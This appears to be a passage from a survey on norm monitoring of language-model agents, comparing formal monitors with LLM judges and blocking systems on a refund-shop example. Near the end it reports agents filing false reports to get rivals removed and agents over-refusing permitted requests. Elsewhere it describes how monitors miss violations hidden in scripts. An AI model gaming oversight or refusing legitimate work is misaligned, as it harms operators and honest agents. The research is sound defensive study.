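A formal monitor gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same events and formula. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) use this property to score how well agents follow procedures, without relying on a judge. For comparison, they also asked a judge about each log five times and averaged the answers.

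Setting a model's temperature to zero removes most of the random variation in its answers, but its verdict can still change when the policy is reworded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an agent that republished copyrighted public-health material. A DeepSeek model labelled this safe in all three runs under the original policy, and did so again after the researchers reworded the policy in the passive voice. When a third wording put the exception for authorised use first, without changing what the policy allowed, the model labelled the same behaviour unsafe. This is one example chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. The shop couldn't find one by rerunning the same prompt. It would have to reword N1, for instance as "a refund above $200 needs a supervisor's earlier approval", and compare the verdicts.

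Replacing the judge can change the results too. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash scored the same 2,070 records of agents' behaviour. On one measure that runs from 0 to 1, their scores had a correlation of 0.918, but Qwen's average was 0.427 and Gemini's was 0.597. The two models would mostly rank the agents similarly, but if the shop investigated every run that scored below 0.5, switching models could sharply change its workload.

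A monitor with a language-model labeller has a milder form of this weakness, because a new labeller may assign different events. If the shop saves the labels with the log, an outside auditor can recompute the verdicts from them and dispute each label separately.

### What an auditor can check afterwards

If the agent's operator disputes the finding that the agent broke N1, the monitor can produce the formula, the $350 refund on order 17 and the steps at which the formula changed. The auditor can then confirm the refund in the payment records and search the supervisors' system for an approval. Anyone who accepts the formula and the records can check the finding without relying on the monitor's judgement.

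A judge explains its verdict in prose, which is easier to read but harder to test. In the copyright example, the explanation for "safe" described the agent's work as harmless research for educational purposes. The explanation for "unsafe" was that the agent hadn't verified its authorisation for commercial use. Both sound reasonable, and an auditor who saw only one couldn't tell that the order of the policy's clauses had decided the verdict.

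A judge's explanation is more useful when it cites the log. For some of its measures, *Foundations of Proactive Agents* requires judges to cite tool calls and quote from the log, and accepts a score only after checking that the cited material exists. For N1, a judge would have to cite the log entry for the refund and, if it found no violation, the one for the approval. The check would expose an invented approval, but it can't confirm that the judge interpreted the entries correctly.

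Judges have one advantage here. A judge reading the whole log might notice the approval for order 18, which the monitor's explanation leaves out, and suggest that the agent had mixed up the two orders. The judge could add this suggestion after the monitor has established the violation. A wrong guess about the cause at that point would do less harm than a wrong verdict.

### Dividing the rules between them

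For some rules, using both a formal monitor and a language model is better. *RvLLM* (2025) had language models look for violations of Singapore's Rapid Transit Systems Act, then added a formal checker that used the same model to interpret the text. The combined system reported a violation if either the model or the checker found one.

| Model | Violations found: model alone → both | Safe cases correctly cleared: model alone → both |
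|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% → 81.1% | 95.7% → 91.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39.1% → 65.1% | 95.7% → 95.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 11.8% → 30.0% | 100% → 100% |

Adding a second detector can't reduce the number of violations found under this scheme, so some improvement was expected. The size of the gain is more informative. The checker caught many violations that the model had missed, although it got its facts from the same model, and it added few false alarms. This fits Alamdari and colleagues' finding that judges can have the facts and still reach the wrong verdict. The results don't show how well the checker would have done alone.

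The choice for the shop depends mostly on what each rule asks:

| Rule | Better method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| N1, approval before a large refund | Monitor | The payment and approval records contain everything it needs |
| N2, refund within 48 hours of accepting a return | Monitor, with a language model to detect acceptances made in chat | The deadline is exact, but the agent may accept a return in any words |
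| N3, voucher after a missed refund | Monitor | It follows from the verdict on N2 and the voucher records |
| Never tell a customer that a supervisor has approved a refund when none has | Both | A language model finds the claim, and software compares it with the approval records |
| Cite only order numbers that a tool has returned | Monitor | Software can extract the numbers and look for them in the tool results |
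| Give no misleading advice | Judge, with people checking a sample | No formula defines "misleading" |

The rule about order numbers resembles a test from Elkoussy and Perez, which requires every file path, identifier or number in an agent's answer to appear in an earlier tool result. This catches an agent that answers from memory, even when the answer is right. It wouldn't catch an agent that swapped two real numbers from the records, so it covers only part of what people mean by a truthful answer.

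In the rows that need both, the language model answers a narrow question about one message and the software does the rest. *LogiDebrief* divides the work similarly for emergency calls in Nashville. A language model helps identify the kind of incident and the critical conditions, and temporal logic checks whether the call-taker followed the required procedure.

The last row of the table is the weakest. The judge in *PROBE* would have given the shop far too many false alarms, while GPT-4 in the household test would have missed half of the violations. A shop can't tell which kind of judge it has until people label some of its own conversations. That sample should include conversations the judge cleared, because checking only the ones it flagged wouldn't show which violations it missed.

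## Where were norm monitors deployed before, and where did they fall short?

The comparisons between monitors and judges come from benchmarks, invented stories and simulations, whereas earlier deployments involved real fish sales, grant payments and computer networks. The record of those deployments is easy to misread because "failure" can mean that a system broke in use, that it worked only under narrow conditions, or that nobody adopted it. The first two should worry a shop most, because a sound method can go unused if it came too early or cost too much. In several cases the published reports stop, which doesn't show that anything failed.

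### Institutions made of software

Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona spent years building electronic institutions, the regulated meeting places with a fixed message format described earlier. Besides this format and a vocabulary, an institution needs a structure for whole conversations. *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) compares this structure to a play. Each *scene* is a conversation between roles, such as buyer and auctioneer. The designer draws it as a graph whose nodes are the states of the conversation. Each arrow is labelled with a message pattern or a time limit that moves the conversation to its next state.

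A larger graph connects the scenes and shows which roles may move between them. In the fish auction, a buyer has to pass through an admission scene to reach the auction room, and can leave the building only after paying.

Norms link what happens in one scene to what must happen in another. They use the expression uttered(s, m), which means that somebody has sent a message matching the pattern m in scene s. Without its deadline, the shop's N2 would look roughly like this:

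uttered(returns, accept(agent, customer, order o)) → uttered(payments, refund(agent, customer, order o))

The program that blocks an agent's invalid messages is called a governor. It holds a copy of the rules and tracks its agent's obligations. A buyer's agent can't bid on a box that isn't for sale, because the governor doesn't forward the bid. Preventing violations this way is called regimentation, and it leaves the institution with few violations to detect.

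### Selling fish by software agent

The institute's first auction system, Fishmarket, copied the procedure of the Blanes fish auction. According to Noriega, the designers had to adapt the auction clock because software agents react much faster than people. They also had to add a tie-breaking rule, because two agents with the same strategy could keep making identical bids and block the sale.

Its successor, MASFIT, connected software agents to working auction houses. The price in these auctions drops about four times a second until a buyer stops it (Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, 2004). A company that wanted fish from several ports had to send someone to each. MASFIT let buyers and their agents bid remotely in several auctions at once, while the sale went on as before for the people in the hall.

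In one recorded run, three agents tried to buy the same lot of sardines in Tarragona, with price limits of €12.50, €12 and €10. Each agent gave its limit to a second program, which ran on the auction house's computers so that the buyer wouldn't lose the fish because of a slow connection. The program with the €12.50 limit bid at €12.40, the first price below its limit, and won. Its owner had asked for four boxes from either Tarragona or Vilanova and got three.

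Rules outside the software also helped make these bids reliable. Each auction house decided which buyers to admit, and a person had to register with the house before sending an agent. *Fencing the Open Fields* (Noriega, 2006) adds that remote buyers would have to sign a contract and provide financial guarantees. The auction house knew who had to pay if an agent made a foolish bid.

Cuni and colleagues tried the system with the Tarragona and Vilanova auctions in an EU-funded pilot. They tested two bidding strategies in simulation, and some users checked whether the agents' bids looked reasonable. They report no error rates and no results against human buyers, so the pilot shows that the system could run but not how well the agents traded.

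Reports of what happened next are not fully consistent. In 2004, Cuni and colleagues wrote that MASFIT was entering commercial use. In 2006, Noriega wrote that it was still in user tests and that its release depended on the business plans of AUTEC, the firm that supplied the auctions' clocks and bidding devices. In *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, from about the same time, he called it a production system.

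Chever and Cahagne (2025), in *Study on the digitalisation at first sale stage*, list seven computer systems for selling fish in Europe, and MASFIT is not among them. In Spain, 14 auctions with connected online sales use MercaPesca and two use KOSMOS. The list doesn't show when or why MASFIT ended, or whether some of its software is still used under another name.

Remote bidding has done well. Chever and Cahagne found that only 10% to 40% of buyers in highly digitalised auctions still attend in person, although many Spanish buyers do, some because they want to see the fish before paying. MASFIT's designers expected additional buyers to raise prices, and people in the trade now report that effect, but the available price data show no clear change. This evidence does not show whether buyers wanted software agents to bid for them.

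### Where strict rules stop working

Noriega acknowledges the limits of the institutions he helped build. The designer fixes every convention in advance, each with a single, precise meaning, and changing one requires a new specification. Every agent must comply, and the governor blocks any action that breaks a convention. He considers these restrictions suitable for electronic commerce, where the parties want to know beforehand who bears which risk.

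Noriega doubts that it suits a hospital, where a doctor may have to depart from a protocol to treat an unusual patient. Public procurement also leaves officials some discretion. Contracts between firms are harder still, because the partners may amend them, and a firm that alleges a breach has to be able to prove it. An institution for such contracts would have to detect violations, assign blame and take corrective action. In his closing remarks, he lists blame, punishment and the repair of harm among what designers still had to capture.

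Electronic institutions worked under narrow conditions that their designers chose. They were built to prevent violations, so they provide little evidence about how well a monitor finds violations.

Modgil and colleagues worked on the contract problem, but their engine-repair scenarios tested a prototype, not a deployed system. The test therefore doesn't show that the monitor failed in use or that firms considered it and turned it down.

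The most widely used system resembling an electronic institution has been Compranet, through which Mexican law requires federal agencies and publicly owned companies to make all their purchases. Noriega presents it as a working example of an electronic institution, although the government's Comptroller's Office developed it itself. The office built a prototype in 1995, began introducing the system in 1996 and had all its functions running by about 2002.

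Compranet's rules are strict but simple. An agency publishes a call for bids, and every participating supplier sees the answers to every other supplier's questions. The system enforces the deadlines, stores copies of the documents for appeals and audits, and keeps bids secret until the agency awards the contract. Nobody had to persuade buyers and sellers that agent technology was worthwhile, because they had no other legal way to trade.

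### Why few companies adopted agent platforms

Most multi-agent software had no such law behind it. *Comparison of Multi-Agent Platform Usability for Industrial-Grade Applications* (2024) examines why companies rarely use agent platforms, the toolkits for building multi-agent systems. It draws on an earlier survey of 152 applications, which concluded that agents had succeeded in a significant number of cases, mostly in niche markets. Universities helped develop 69% of the applications and initiated 61%. Only 46 had reached the top two levels of a nine-level technological maturity scale, where a system is ready for ordinary operation.

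The surveyors could confirm that 89 of the 152 applications were still active. The 2024 study takes this as a sign that many of the others had been abandoned. That is plausible, but some companies may still have been using their systems without confirming it. The survey is also more than ten years old.

These figures are only indirect evidence about norm monitoring, because they cover every kind of multi-agent application. The examples in the 2024 study include ship scheduling, military simulation and the control of a waste incinerator, and none of the applications it describes is a norm monitor. A company that rejected agents for scheduling lorries might still have found a use for software that checks deadlines.

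Opinion within the field was more favourable. Leitão and Karnouskos, in *A Survey on Factors That Impact Industrial Agent Acceptance*, asked 118 people about agents in industrial settings such as factories. Of these, 81% considered agents a promising approach and 67% considered them mature enough for production, but 70% agreed that their usefulness still had to be proved in practice. Among engineers and developers, 55% considered agents mature enough, compared with 72% of managers.

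Half of the respondents worked at universities, and the researchers recruited them through a committee on industrial agents, related conferences and agent-developer mailing lists, so companies that had considered the technology and rejected it were unlikely to be included. Even in this sympathetic group, 59% thought that other technologies could implement the same ideas, which may partly explain the low adoption. The 2024 study notes that developers sometimes build something close to a multi-agent system without knowing it or using the field's tools, and a count of agent platforms would miss these systems.

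The study's main explanation is that researchers and companies need different things from software. A research prototype only has to support an experiment and a publication, while a company needs automated tests, monitoring, regular updates and somebody to maintain the code. Researchers have little reason to provide these without commercial users, and software that lacks them attracts few such users. In 2005, a European roadmap estimated that agent systems would need at least 20 years to mature. The 2024 study found that industry's acceptance of them had changed little since then.

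Researchers in the field have made similar complaints about small test domains. Leitão and Karnouskos note that many demonstrations took place in laboratories and that long-term proof of usefulness was lacking. Much of the monitoring research fits this description, with test cases that include three robots in six offices, a smart home with two sensors to choose from, and an engine contract in which a day lasts a minute. Such examples can show that an algorithm is correct, but not what happens when the log is badly labelled or a busy engineer has to maintain the rules.

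Incompatible notations were probably another obstacle. Fornara, Oliveira and Tampitsikas compare several models of agent institutions. The monitors in earlier sections differ as much, and a company that wrote its rules as event-calculus programs would have to rewrite them for a monitor that takes rules in temporal logic. *Comparison of Multi-Agent Platform Usability for Industrial-Grade Applications* cites weak standards and the difficulty of benchmarking among the barriers to adoption.

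### Two years of logs at Google

MonPoly, the monitor for first-order rules with time limits, has a better record. It came more from computer security and database research than from agent research. It reads a log, so nobody has to build an agent to use it.

Basin, Caronni and colleagues, in *Scalable Offline Monitoring*, used it to check more than 35,000 computers that had access to sensitive resources at Google. The computers produced about a terabyte of log data a day. The researchers extracted the relevant events from two years of logs, which left 26 billion events, and wrote six rules, including these:

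- A computer must install the latest configuration at least every three days, unless it is switched off or away from the company network.
- A remote login session must not last longer than 24 hours.
- Entering a password must take at least one second, because a faster entry suggests that a script is doing it.

These resemble N1 and N2 in form and needed the same care with exceptions. A newly installed computer has no record of earlier updates, so a simple version of the update rule would have reported it immediately. The researchers added a condition that the computer must have been running a day or two earlier.

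One machine would have needed about three weeks to check each rule. The researchers divided the events into 10,000 slices, keeping all events from the same computer together, and spread the slices over 1,000 machines. They proved that dividing a log this way neither loses violations nor creates false ones, provided that each slice contains every event that could affect the rule. Five of the rules then took two to about two and a half hours each. The rule on login sessions took almost 12 hours, because its formula was more complicated and a few slices were much larger than the rest.

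The shop could divide its log by order number, since N1, N2 and N3 each concern a single order. A limit on a customer's yearly refunds would require dividing the log by customer instead, because dividing it by order could separate two refunds that exceed the limit only when added together.

The violations recorded at Google remain confidential, so outsiders can't judge how many alarms were useful. The researchers describe two patterns. Some people used their computers on Monday mornings to reach sensitive resources before the machines had updated after the weekend. The monitor also helped identify when updates had stopped working properly on certain types of computer. Both findings came from comparing violations across many machines, and an investigator looking at one computer could easily have missed them.

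### The Internet Computer

The Google study checked stored logs. *Monitoring the Internet Computer*, by Basin, Dietiker and colleagues, also tested whether MonPoly could keep up with a running system. The Internet Computer is a blockchain-based platform that runs applications on more than 1,200 machines. The researchers worked with its developers to write eight policies. They could apply only four to the production logs, because the others needed detailed entries that the platform records during tests but leaves out in normal operation to save capacity.

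They then replayed three hours of production logs at their original speed:

| Policy | Could MonPoly keep up? |
|---|---|
| No machine may log a serious error | Yes, with short delays during bursts |
| Machines in one data centre must not restart too often | Yes, with short delays during bursts |
| A machine must not log much more or less than its peers | No; it began to fall behind after about 13 minutes |
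| Machines must not receive connections from outside their group | No; it fell behind immediately |

The researchers ended a run once the monitor was ten minutes late. Spreading the work over several processors helped, but the two slow policies, which both needed repeated calculations over many machines, were still too slow. The replay began with events that the software had already extracted, so delays in a live system would be somewhat longer.

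MonPoly did better on logs from the platform's own tests, where all eight policies applied. It finished nearly all runs within half an hour and never extended a test by more than 23%. The developers added it to their regular testing process, giving it at least one lasting use outside a research experiment.

The experience also produced the clearest example of a monitor breaking in use. Engineers tend to treat log messages as notes for other people and reword them freely. After they reworded some, the program that converted messages into events no longer recognised them, and the monitoring stopped working. The researchers wrote tests to catch such changes and recommended a fixed format for log entries. They had no solution for cases where an engineer moves a logging command to another place in the program, which changes what the message means but not its wording.

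Writing the policies took several rounds. In most cases the logs at first lacked the information needed. Sometimes the engineers added it, and sometimes they decided that this was impractical and the researchers dropped the policy. Each early alarm could mean a fault in the system, a vague policy or a mistake in the formula, and in some cases the researchers had to ask an engineer which it was. One formula that counted each machine's log messages left out the machines that had logged nothing, even though it was meant to detect them.

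By the time they published, Basin and colleagues had found more kinds of real faults while drafting the policies than while running the final versions. The shop might likewise find problems while deciding exactly what N1 requires, before the monitor raises its first alarm.

### Auditing a data-protection law

The rules in these two studies came from people who knew the systems. *Monitoring the GDPR*, by Arfelt, Basin and Debois, started instead from a law that was not written for monitoring. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations handle personal data in the European Union. The paper sorted the regulation's 99 articles by whether a log could show compliance.

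They could write checkable formulas for some of the most important duties. An organisation must have consent or another legal basis before it uses personal data. It must give people access to their data within 30 days of a request, which has the same form as N2, and delete data within 30 days when someone is entitled to ask for that. Much of the law fell outside the monitor's reach:

| Part of the GDPR | Example | Why MonPoly couldn't check it |
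|---|---|---|
| The legal framework | How national authorities operate | It doesn't regulate the organisation's own conduct |
| Organisational duties | Appointing a data protection officer | It doesn't concern actions that a system logs |
| The content of data and messages | Keeping personal data accurate | Somebody has to interpret the content |
| Data minimisation | Collecting only the data that a purpose requires | The data might still be used later |
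| Storage limitation | Deleting data once it has served its purpose | The article sets no fixed deadline |

A formula can miss the point of the rule it is meant to express. For data minimisation, researchers tried "if the organisation collects data, it eventually uses them". An airline that collects a passenger's emergency contact would violate this formula if it never needed to use the contact.

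Where the law regulates the content of a message, the researchers divided the work between people and software. A person can review the standard letter a company sends when it collects data, and the monitor can check that every customer received it. This works less well for a language-model agent, which may write a different letter each time.

They tested the formulas on a log from the Dreyer Foundation, a Danish organisation that awards grants to lawyers and architects. It contained 12,151 events from 587 applications. MonPoly processed it almost instantly and reported 17 violations:

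- In seven cases, an applicant's bank account number entered the system before the foundation had approved the grant and had a reason to hold it.
- In one case, the foundation paid a grant with no approval on record.
- In eight cases, an applicant withdrew and the log showed no deletion of the application.
- In one case, the log recorded a payment after it had recorded the application as complete.

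The log dates from 2013 to 2015, before the GDPR applied, so the foundation wasn't breaking that law. The payment without an approval is still the kind of finding the shop would want from N1.

The log contained no entries such as "consent given" or "data deleted", so Arfelt and colleagues had to work out by hand what each entry implied. They counted the receipt of an application as consent, which is a strong inference because applicants couldn't submit the form without ticking a box. They also counted the entry "complete" as a deletion, because the foundation had no further reason to keep the data. But if an employee marked an application as complete and left the file on a server, the monitor would still report that the foundation had deleted it.

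The mapping also affects which violations the audit finds. The log may show no deletion either because nobody deleted the file or because nobody recorded the deletion. The log had no entries relevant to some duties, such as giving people access to their data, so the audit couldn't test those duties.

### Which of these conditions language-model agents meet

The three MonPoly studies share an author, David Basin, whose group developed the tool. They show that it can handle real logs when experts are on hand, but not that an ordinary company could manage without them. With that reservation, the conditions that helped the earlier systems can be compared with the shop's situation:

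| What helped | Does the shop have it? |
|---|---|
| A log existed without the help of the agents' owners | Yes, though it may lack useful fields |
| One organisation controlled the system, the rules and the log | Yes; a marketplace of other people's agents would not |
| Each log entry had a settled meaning | Mostly for tool calls, but not for chat messages |
| The rules concerned who did what, and when | Yes for N1 to N3, but not for a ban on misleading advice |
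| Somebody could explain the log and correct the rules | Only if the shop assigns someone to do it |
| The meaning of the log stayed stable | Often not |

The older electronic institutions needed outsiders to write agents that followed their protocols. The shop can record a language-model agent's tool calls without anyone else's cooperation, because the agent already has to send them through software that the shop controls. Promises the agent makes in chat are harder to track. Restricting it to a fixed list of messages would make them easy to track, but would also remove most of the reason for using a language model.

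Checking the formulas is unlikely to be too slow. The Internet Computer's production log contained about 144 relevant events a second, while a shop with 1,000 conversations a day and 20 events in each would produce one roughly every four seconds. The slow policies at the Internet Computer also needed calculations for every event and every machine, whereas N1 needs only the history of a single order. Labelling every chat message with a language model would take far more computing time than checking the formulas.

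Stability is the most worrying condition. The Internet Computer's monitor broke when engineers reworded messages that came from fixed lines of code. A language-model agent words its messages differently in every conversation, and its behaviour may change whenever the shop edits the instructions or switches models. If the shop relies on fixed phrases to detect accepted returns, a new model that says "pop it in the post" instead of "send it back" could prevent N2 from coming into force. A language-model labeller would probably label that phrase correctly, but the shop might not notice when it mislabelled another.

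The Internet Computer's developers used tests to catch changes in their logs, and the shop could do something similar. It could keep a few hundred requests that have a clear right response and run them through the agent after every change of model, instructions or tools. A person could then check whether the labeller finds the acceptances, refunds and approvals in the new conversations. Replaying old transcripts would not be enough, because they contain only the old model's wording.

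## What should happen when a violation is found or foreseen?

Testing the labels makes a monitor's verdicts more reliable, but a verdict changes nothing by itself. If the agent is about to refund $350 on order 17 without an approval, or has just done so, the shop could respond in several ways:

| Response | For the $350 refund | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The payment tool never runs | Before the call runs |
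| Ask a person | The payment waits for a supervisor | Before the call runs |
| Warn | The agent receives a reminder of N1 | Before the call runs |
| Demand repair | Staff review the refund and recover the money if it was wrong | Afterwards |
| Sanction | The shop lowers the agent's refund limit | Afterwards |
| Record only | The violation goes into a report | At any time |

The shop can combine these responses, for instance by blocking the payment, telling the agent why and recording the attempt. Its choice should depend partly on how often the monitor is wrong. Rules that often flag harmless runs, like the five general ones that Kekatos and colleagues tested, are better suited to recording than to blocking.

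### Forbidden acts and missed duties

Blocking can prevent a breach of N1 but not of N2, because a missed refund involves no call to reject. Once the deadline has passed, a monitor can only report the breach and start the repair, which here is N3's voucher.

Current systems handle duties mainly with reminders. ContrAgent, the system described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, messages the agent as soon as a duty arises. If the agent must perform the duty in its next action, ContrAgent rejects any other action. If the rule sets no deadline, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still hasn't performed the duty.

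The end of a session is a poor substitute for a deadline, because a customer's chat may finish two days before the refund is due. The shop would do better with a timer outside the agent that prompts the agent, or alerts staff, at hour 40. Unlike an automatic payment, this leaves time to check a suspicious return.

### Checking a call against the whole run

To block a call, the software running the agent has to hold the call while a monitor decides whether to allow it. AgentSpec (2025) does this with rules that combine a triggering action, a condition and a response. For example, a shop could write a rule that triggers on a refund and blocks the call if the amount exceeds $200. According to Li and colleagues, AgentSpec checks one proposed action at a time and can't use evidence from elsewhere in the trace, such as an approval given twenty steps earlier.

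Their own system, VIGIL, checks the whole run. It enforces the written rules that come with "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools that companies publish for agents. Its language has six basic forms of rule:

| Form | Meaning | A shop rule |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | Something never happens | Never delete an order record |
| Precedence | One action requires an earlier one | N1 |
| Response | One action requires a later one | Refund every accepted return |
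| Bounded response | The later action must come within a set number of events | Tell staff within three events of a failed payment |
| Resolution | Only the final version counts | Check the last change to a customer's address |
| Until | Something is forbidden until a problem is resolved | After a fraud alert, pay nothing until staff clear it |

A rule can require two events to share a value, so N1 can require the approval and the refund to be for the same order. The bounded form counts events instead of hours, so it can't express N2's deadline.

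VIGIL decides with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. For the refund on order 17, the steps would be:

1. VIGIL turns the run so far, including the proposed refund, into a list of facts.
2. It works out what N1 requires of each event. For this refund, some earlier event must have approved order 17.
3. The solver looks for a contradiction. The only approval is for order 18, so the facts and the requirement can't both be true.
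4. The solver returns a smallest set of requirements that conflicts with the facts. This identifies the refund as the call to block.

The deployment can stop the run, ask the user what to do, or restore the agent's workspace to an earlier state and let the agent try again. Restoring the workspace can undo a file edit, but it can't recover money the shop has already paid out.

The researchers tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which contained violations. They compared it with AgentSpec, with Progent, which turns policies into lists of permitted calls, and with Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge:

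| System | Violating runs flagged (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The researchers assembled this test themselves, and most of its violations depend on earlier events, the kind VIGIL was built for. VIGIL's lead nearly disappears on two other benchmarks where a single call usually reveals the violation. On AgentDojo, for example, its F1 score was 94.2%, compared with 94.1% for the judge and 91.9% for AgentSpec.

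VIGIL missed violations that happened inside scripts. In one run, the agent called a script that created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file, but the trace contained only the call to the script. Some false alarms came from mistranslated rules. One rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model that translated it dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

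Flagging 10% of harmless runs is a lot for software that blocks calls. If 1 run in 100 contained a violation, about 9% of the runs VIGIL flagged would contain a real one. A shop with three carefully checked rules should do better, since it can correct a bad translation once and reuse it. Reusing translations would also avoid most of the delay. VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run on average, of which the language model spent 4.05 translating the rules and the solver took 0.27.

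### What blocking does to the task

VIGIL's main test used recordings, so it doesn't show whether a blocked agent would have found a permitted way to finish. Palumbo and colleagues measured this with FORGE, which enforces their Datalog rules. For N1, the shop would write a rule that denies a refund above $200 on an order that has no approval.

When the agent proposes a call, FORGE gathers facts about the call, the earlier events that may have influenced it, and who the agent is acting for. It waits until its record of those events is up to date and then evaluates the rules. If the rules derive neither "deny" nor "allow", a default applies. The default would be "allow" for a shop that lists only forbidden actions and "deny" for one that lists only permitted actions. The agent receives an explanation of any denial and can try something else.

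The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a newer version of tau-bench. Each model attempted each task four times:

| | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: attempts that succeeded | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline: tasks that succeeded all four times | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail: attempts that succeeded | 86.3% | 87.4% |
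| Retail: tasks that succeeded all four times | 71.9% | 74.6% |

Blocking can raise success here because the benchmark checks the final state of the customer database, so a forbidden change makes the task fail. Nearly all of the airline gain came from the 33 of 150 task-model combinations in which FORGE blocked something, where success rose by 31.1 percentage points. The benefit also depended on the model, with GPT-5.2 improving from 63.0% to 77.5% on the airline tasks and Gemini falling from 82.5% to 81.0%.

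The delay was small. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond, and tasks took less than 7% longer overall.

In another test, which closely resembles N1, a group of agents investigating drug side effects needed a supervisor's approval before reading drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. The agents read labels without approval 40 times in 15 trials when FORGE was absent, and never when it was present. A blocked agent requested approval and tried again, which raised the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. The agents still reached the right answer in every trial.

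Stricter rules can reduce task completion much more. On AgentDojo, FORGE's rules about where data came from reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 14.1% to 0.9%, but they also reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. A simpler defence, in which a language model chose which tools to permit based on the user's request, allowed 3.1% of attacks and completed 73.4% of ordinary tasks. The simpler defence might be the better choice for a shop that handles small refunds. Neither result covers everything the agent writes, and most of the remaining harm under FORGE was in the agent's final reply, which the system didn't check.

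### Telling the agent what to do next

An agent that learns only that its call was forbidden may keep repeating it. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines blocking with advice. The system quotes the rule the agent broke and names a permitted call that would make progress. When the agent makes an allowed call, the system adds a reminder of any outstanding duties to the result. It also prevents the agent from declaring the task finished while duties remain, until the agent reaches a limit on the number of calls.

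To prepare this advice, MENTOR translates the company's manual into temporal logic and treats each task as a game. The agent chooses calls, and the environment determines their results. MENTOR works out in advance which calls would break a rule immediately and which would make a later violation unavoidable.

This could prevent the conflict between N1 and N2 over the coffee machine by making the agent get approval before accepting the return. It would work only if the agent accepted returns with a tool, since MENTOR can't control promises made in chat.

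A task counted as passed only if the agent complied in all five runs. On airline tasks adapted from τ²-bench, MENTOR raised the pass rate from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 21% to 40%, but Haiku's change, from 23% to 26%, was well within the margin of error. According to the paper, MENTOR isn't suitable for settings where the agent has to interact with people, so the shop could apply the idea to its tool calls but couldn't use the system as it stands.

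The shop could also simply put the rules in the agent's instructions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* compared these approaches on seven kinds of customer-service work, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
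| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With the rules in its instructions, the agent refused many requests it should have accepted, especially when a task had more than ten rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash is now old, and current models probably follow long instructions better. ContrAgent also grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work. Still, the results fit those of FORGE. With precise rules and useful feedback, blocking doesn't have to reduce how much legitimate work an agent completes.

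### Stepping in before a violation

Alamdari and colleagues tried to intervene earlier still. At each step, their program generates several possible continuations of the agent's behaviour, runs the formal monitor on each, and estimates the chance of a violation within the next three steps. If the chance exceeds a threshold, the program intervenes in one of three ways:

- **Resample:** generate five possible outputs and use the one with the fewest predicted violations.
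- **Remind:** put the unmet part of the rule into the prompt, in English, and tell the model to double-check.
- **Switch:** take the next output from a second copy of the model that has instructions to obey the rules but no instructions to complete the task.

The researchers ran each method 40 times in each of their three simulated environments, using models capable enough to do the tasks but weak enough to break rules fairly often. For every combination of model and environment, at least one method reduced violations without significantly lowering the agents' task scores. The size of the benefit varied, so developers would have to test which method suits their own agent.

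The predictions also assume that the agent receives no new input during the next few steps. That is a serious limitation in a chat, where the customer's next message may determine what the agent does. Looking three steps ahead also doesn't help much with a deadline two days away, and generating continuations at every step requires many extra model calls. For N1, waiting for the agent to propose the refund and then checking it takes less computation.

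### Sanctions for an agent without a memory

Fining traders works because they want money and remember losing it. The shop's agent owns nothing, and it begins each conversation with no record of the last unless the shop keeps notes for it. Telling it on Thursday that it broke N1 on Tuesday affects only Thursday's conversation. Its developers could use the violation in later training, but most shops don't train their own models.

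The shop can still change what the agent can do, by lowering its refund limit or replacing the model. These measures work even if the agent has no interest in avoiding them. Slavkovik and colleagues also note that sanctions can fall on someone other than the agent. In one of their examples, a household robot ignores its owner's request for a beer and goes to recharge, so the owner complains to the manufacturer and asks for a refund. An online marketplace could likewise fine the shop, which has money at stake and can rewrite the agent's instructions. Banning only the agent's account would achieve less if the shop could open another with the same model.

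### Agents that report one another

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026) tests removal as a sanction in simulated markets. Groups of agents competed for votes on social media posts, for users' preference between chatbots, or for fish from a shared lake. They had to follow rules based on real policies and could report one another. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

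Half of the agents in each group were "bad". Some came from a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these markets. Others had instructions to win at all costs, and some versions of these instructions included hints or explicit orders to misuse the reporting system.

At first, any report removed the accused agent. Agents trained on the bad data used this against their rivals, although nobody had taught them to. In the social media and chatbot markets, they filed so many false reports that good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing market, their reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because removing a rival that overfished left more fish for everyone else.

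The researchers then tried four other arrangements. They plotted the share of rule-breakers removed against the share of innocent agents removed, and compared the area under this curve with the result of removing agents at random. A score of 1 is no better than chance. These are the scores for bad agents trained on the unrelated data:

| What happens after a report | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
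|---|---|---|---|
| The accused is removed immediately | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A small language model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| As above, and a rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
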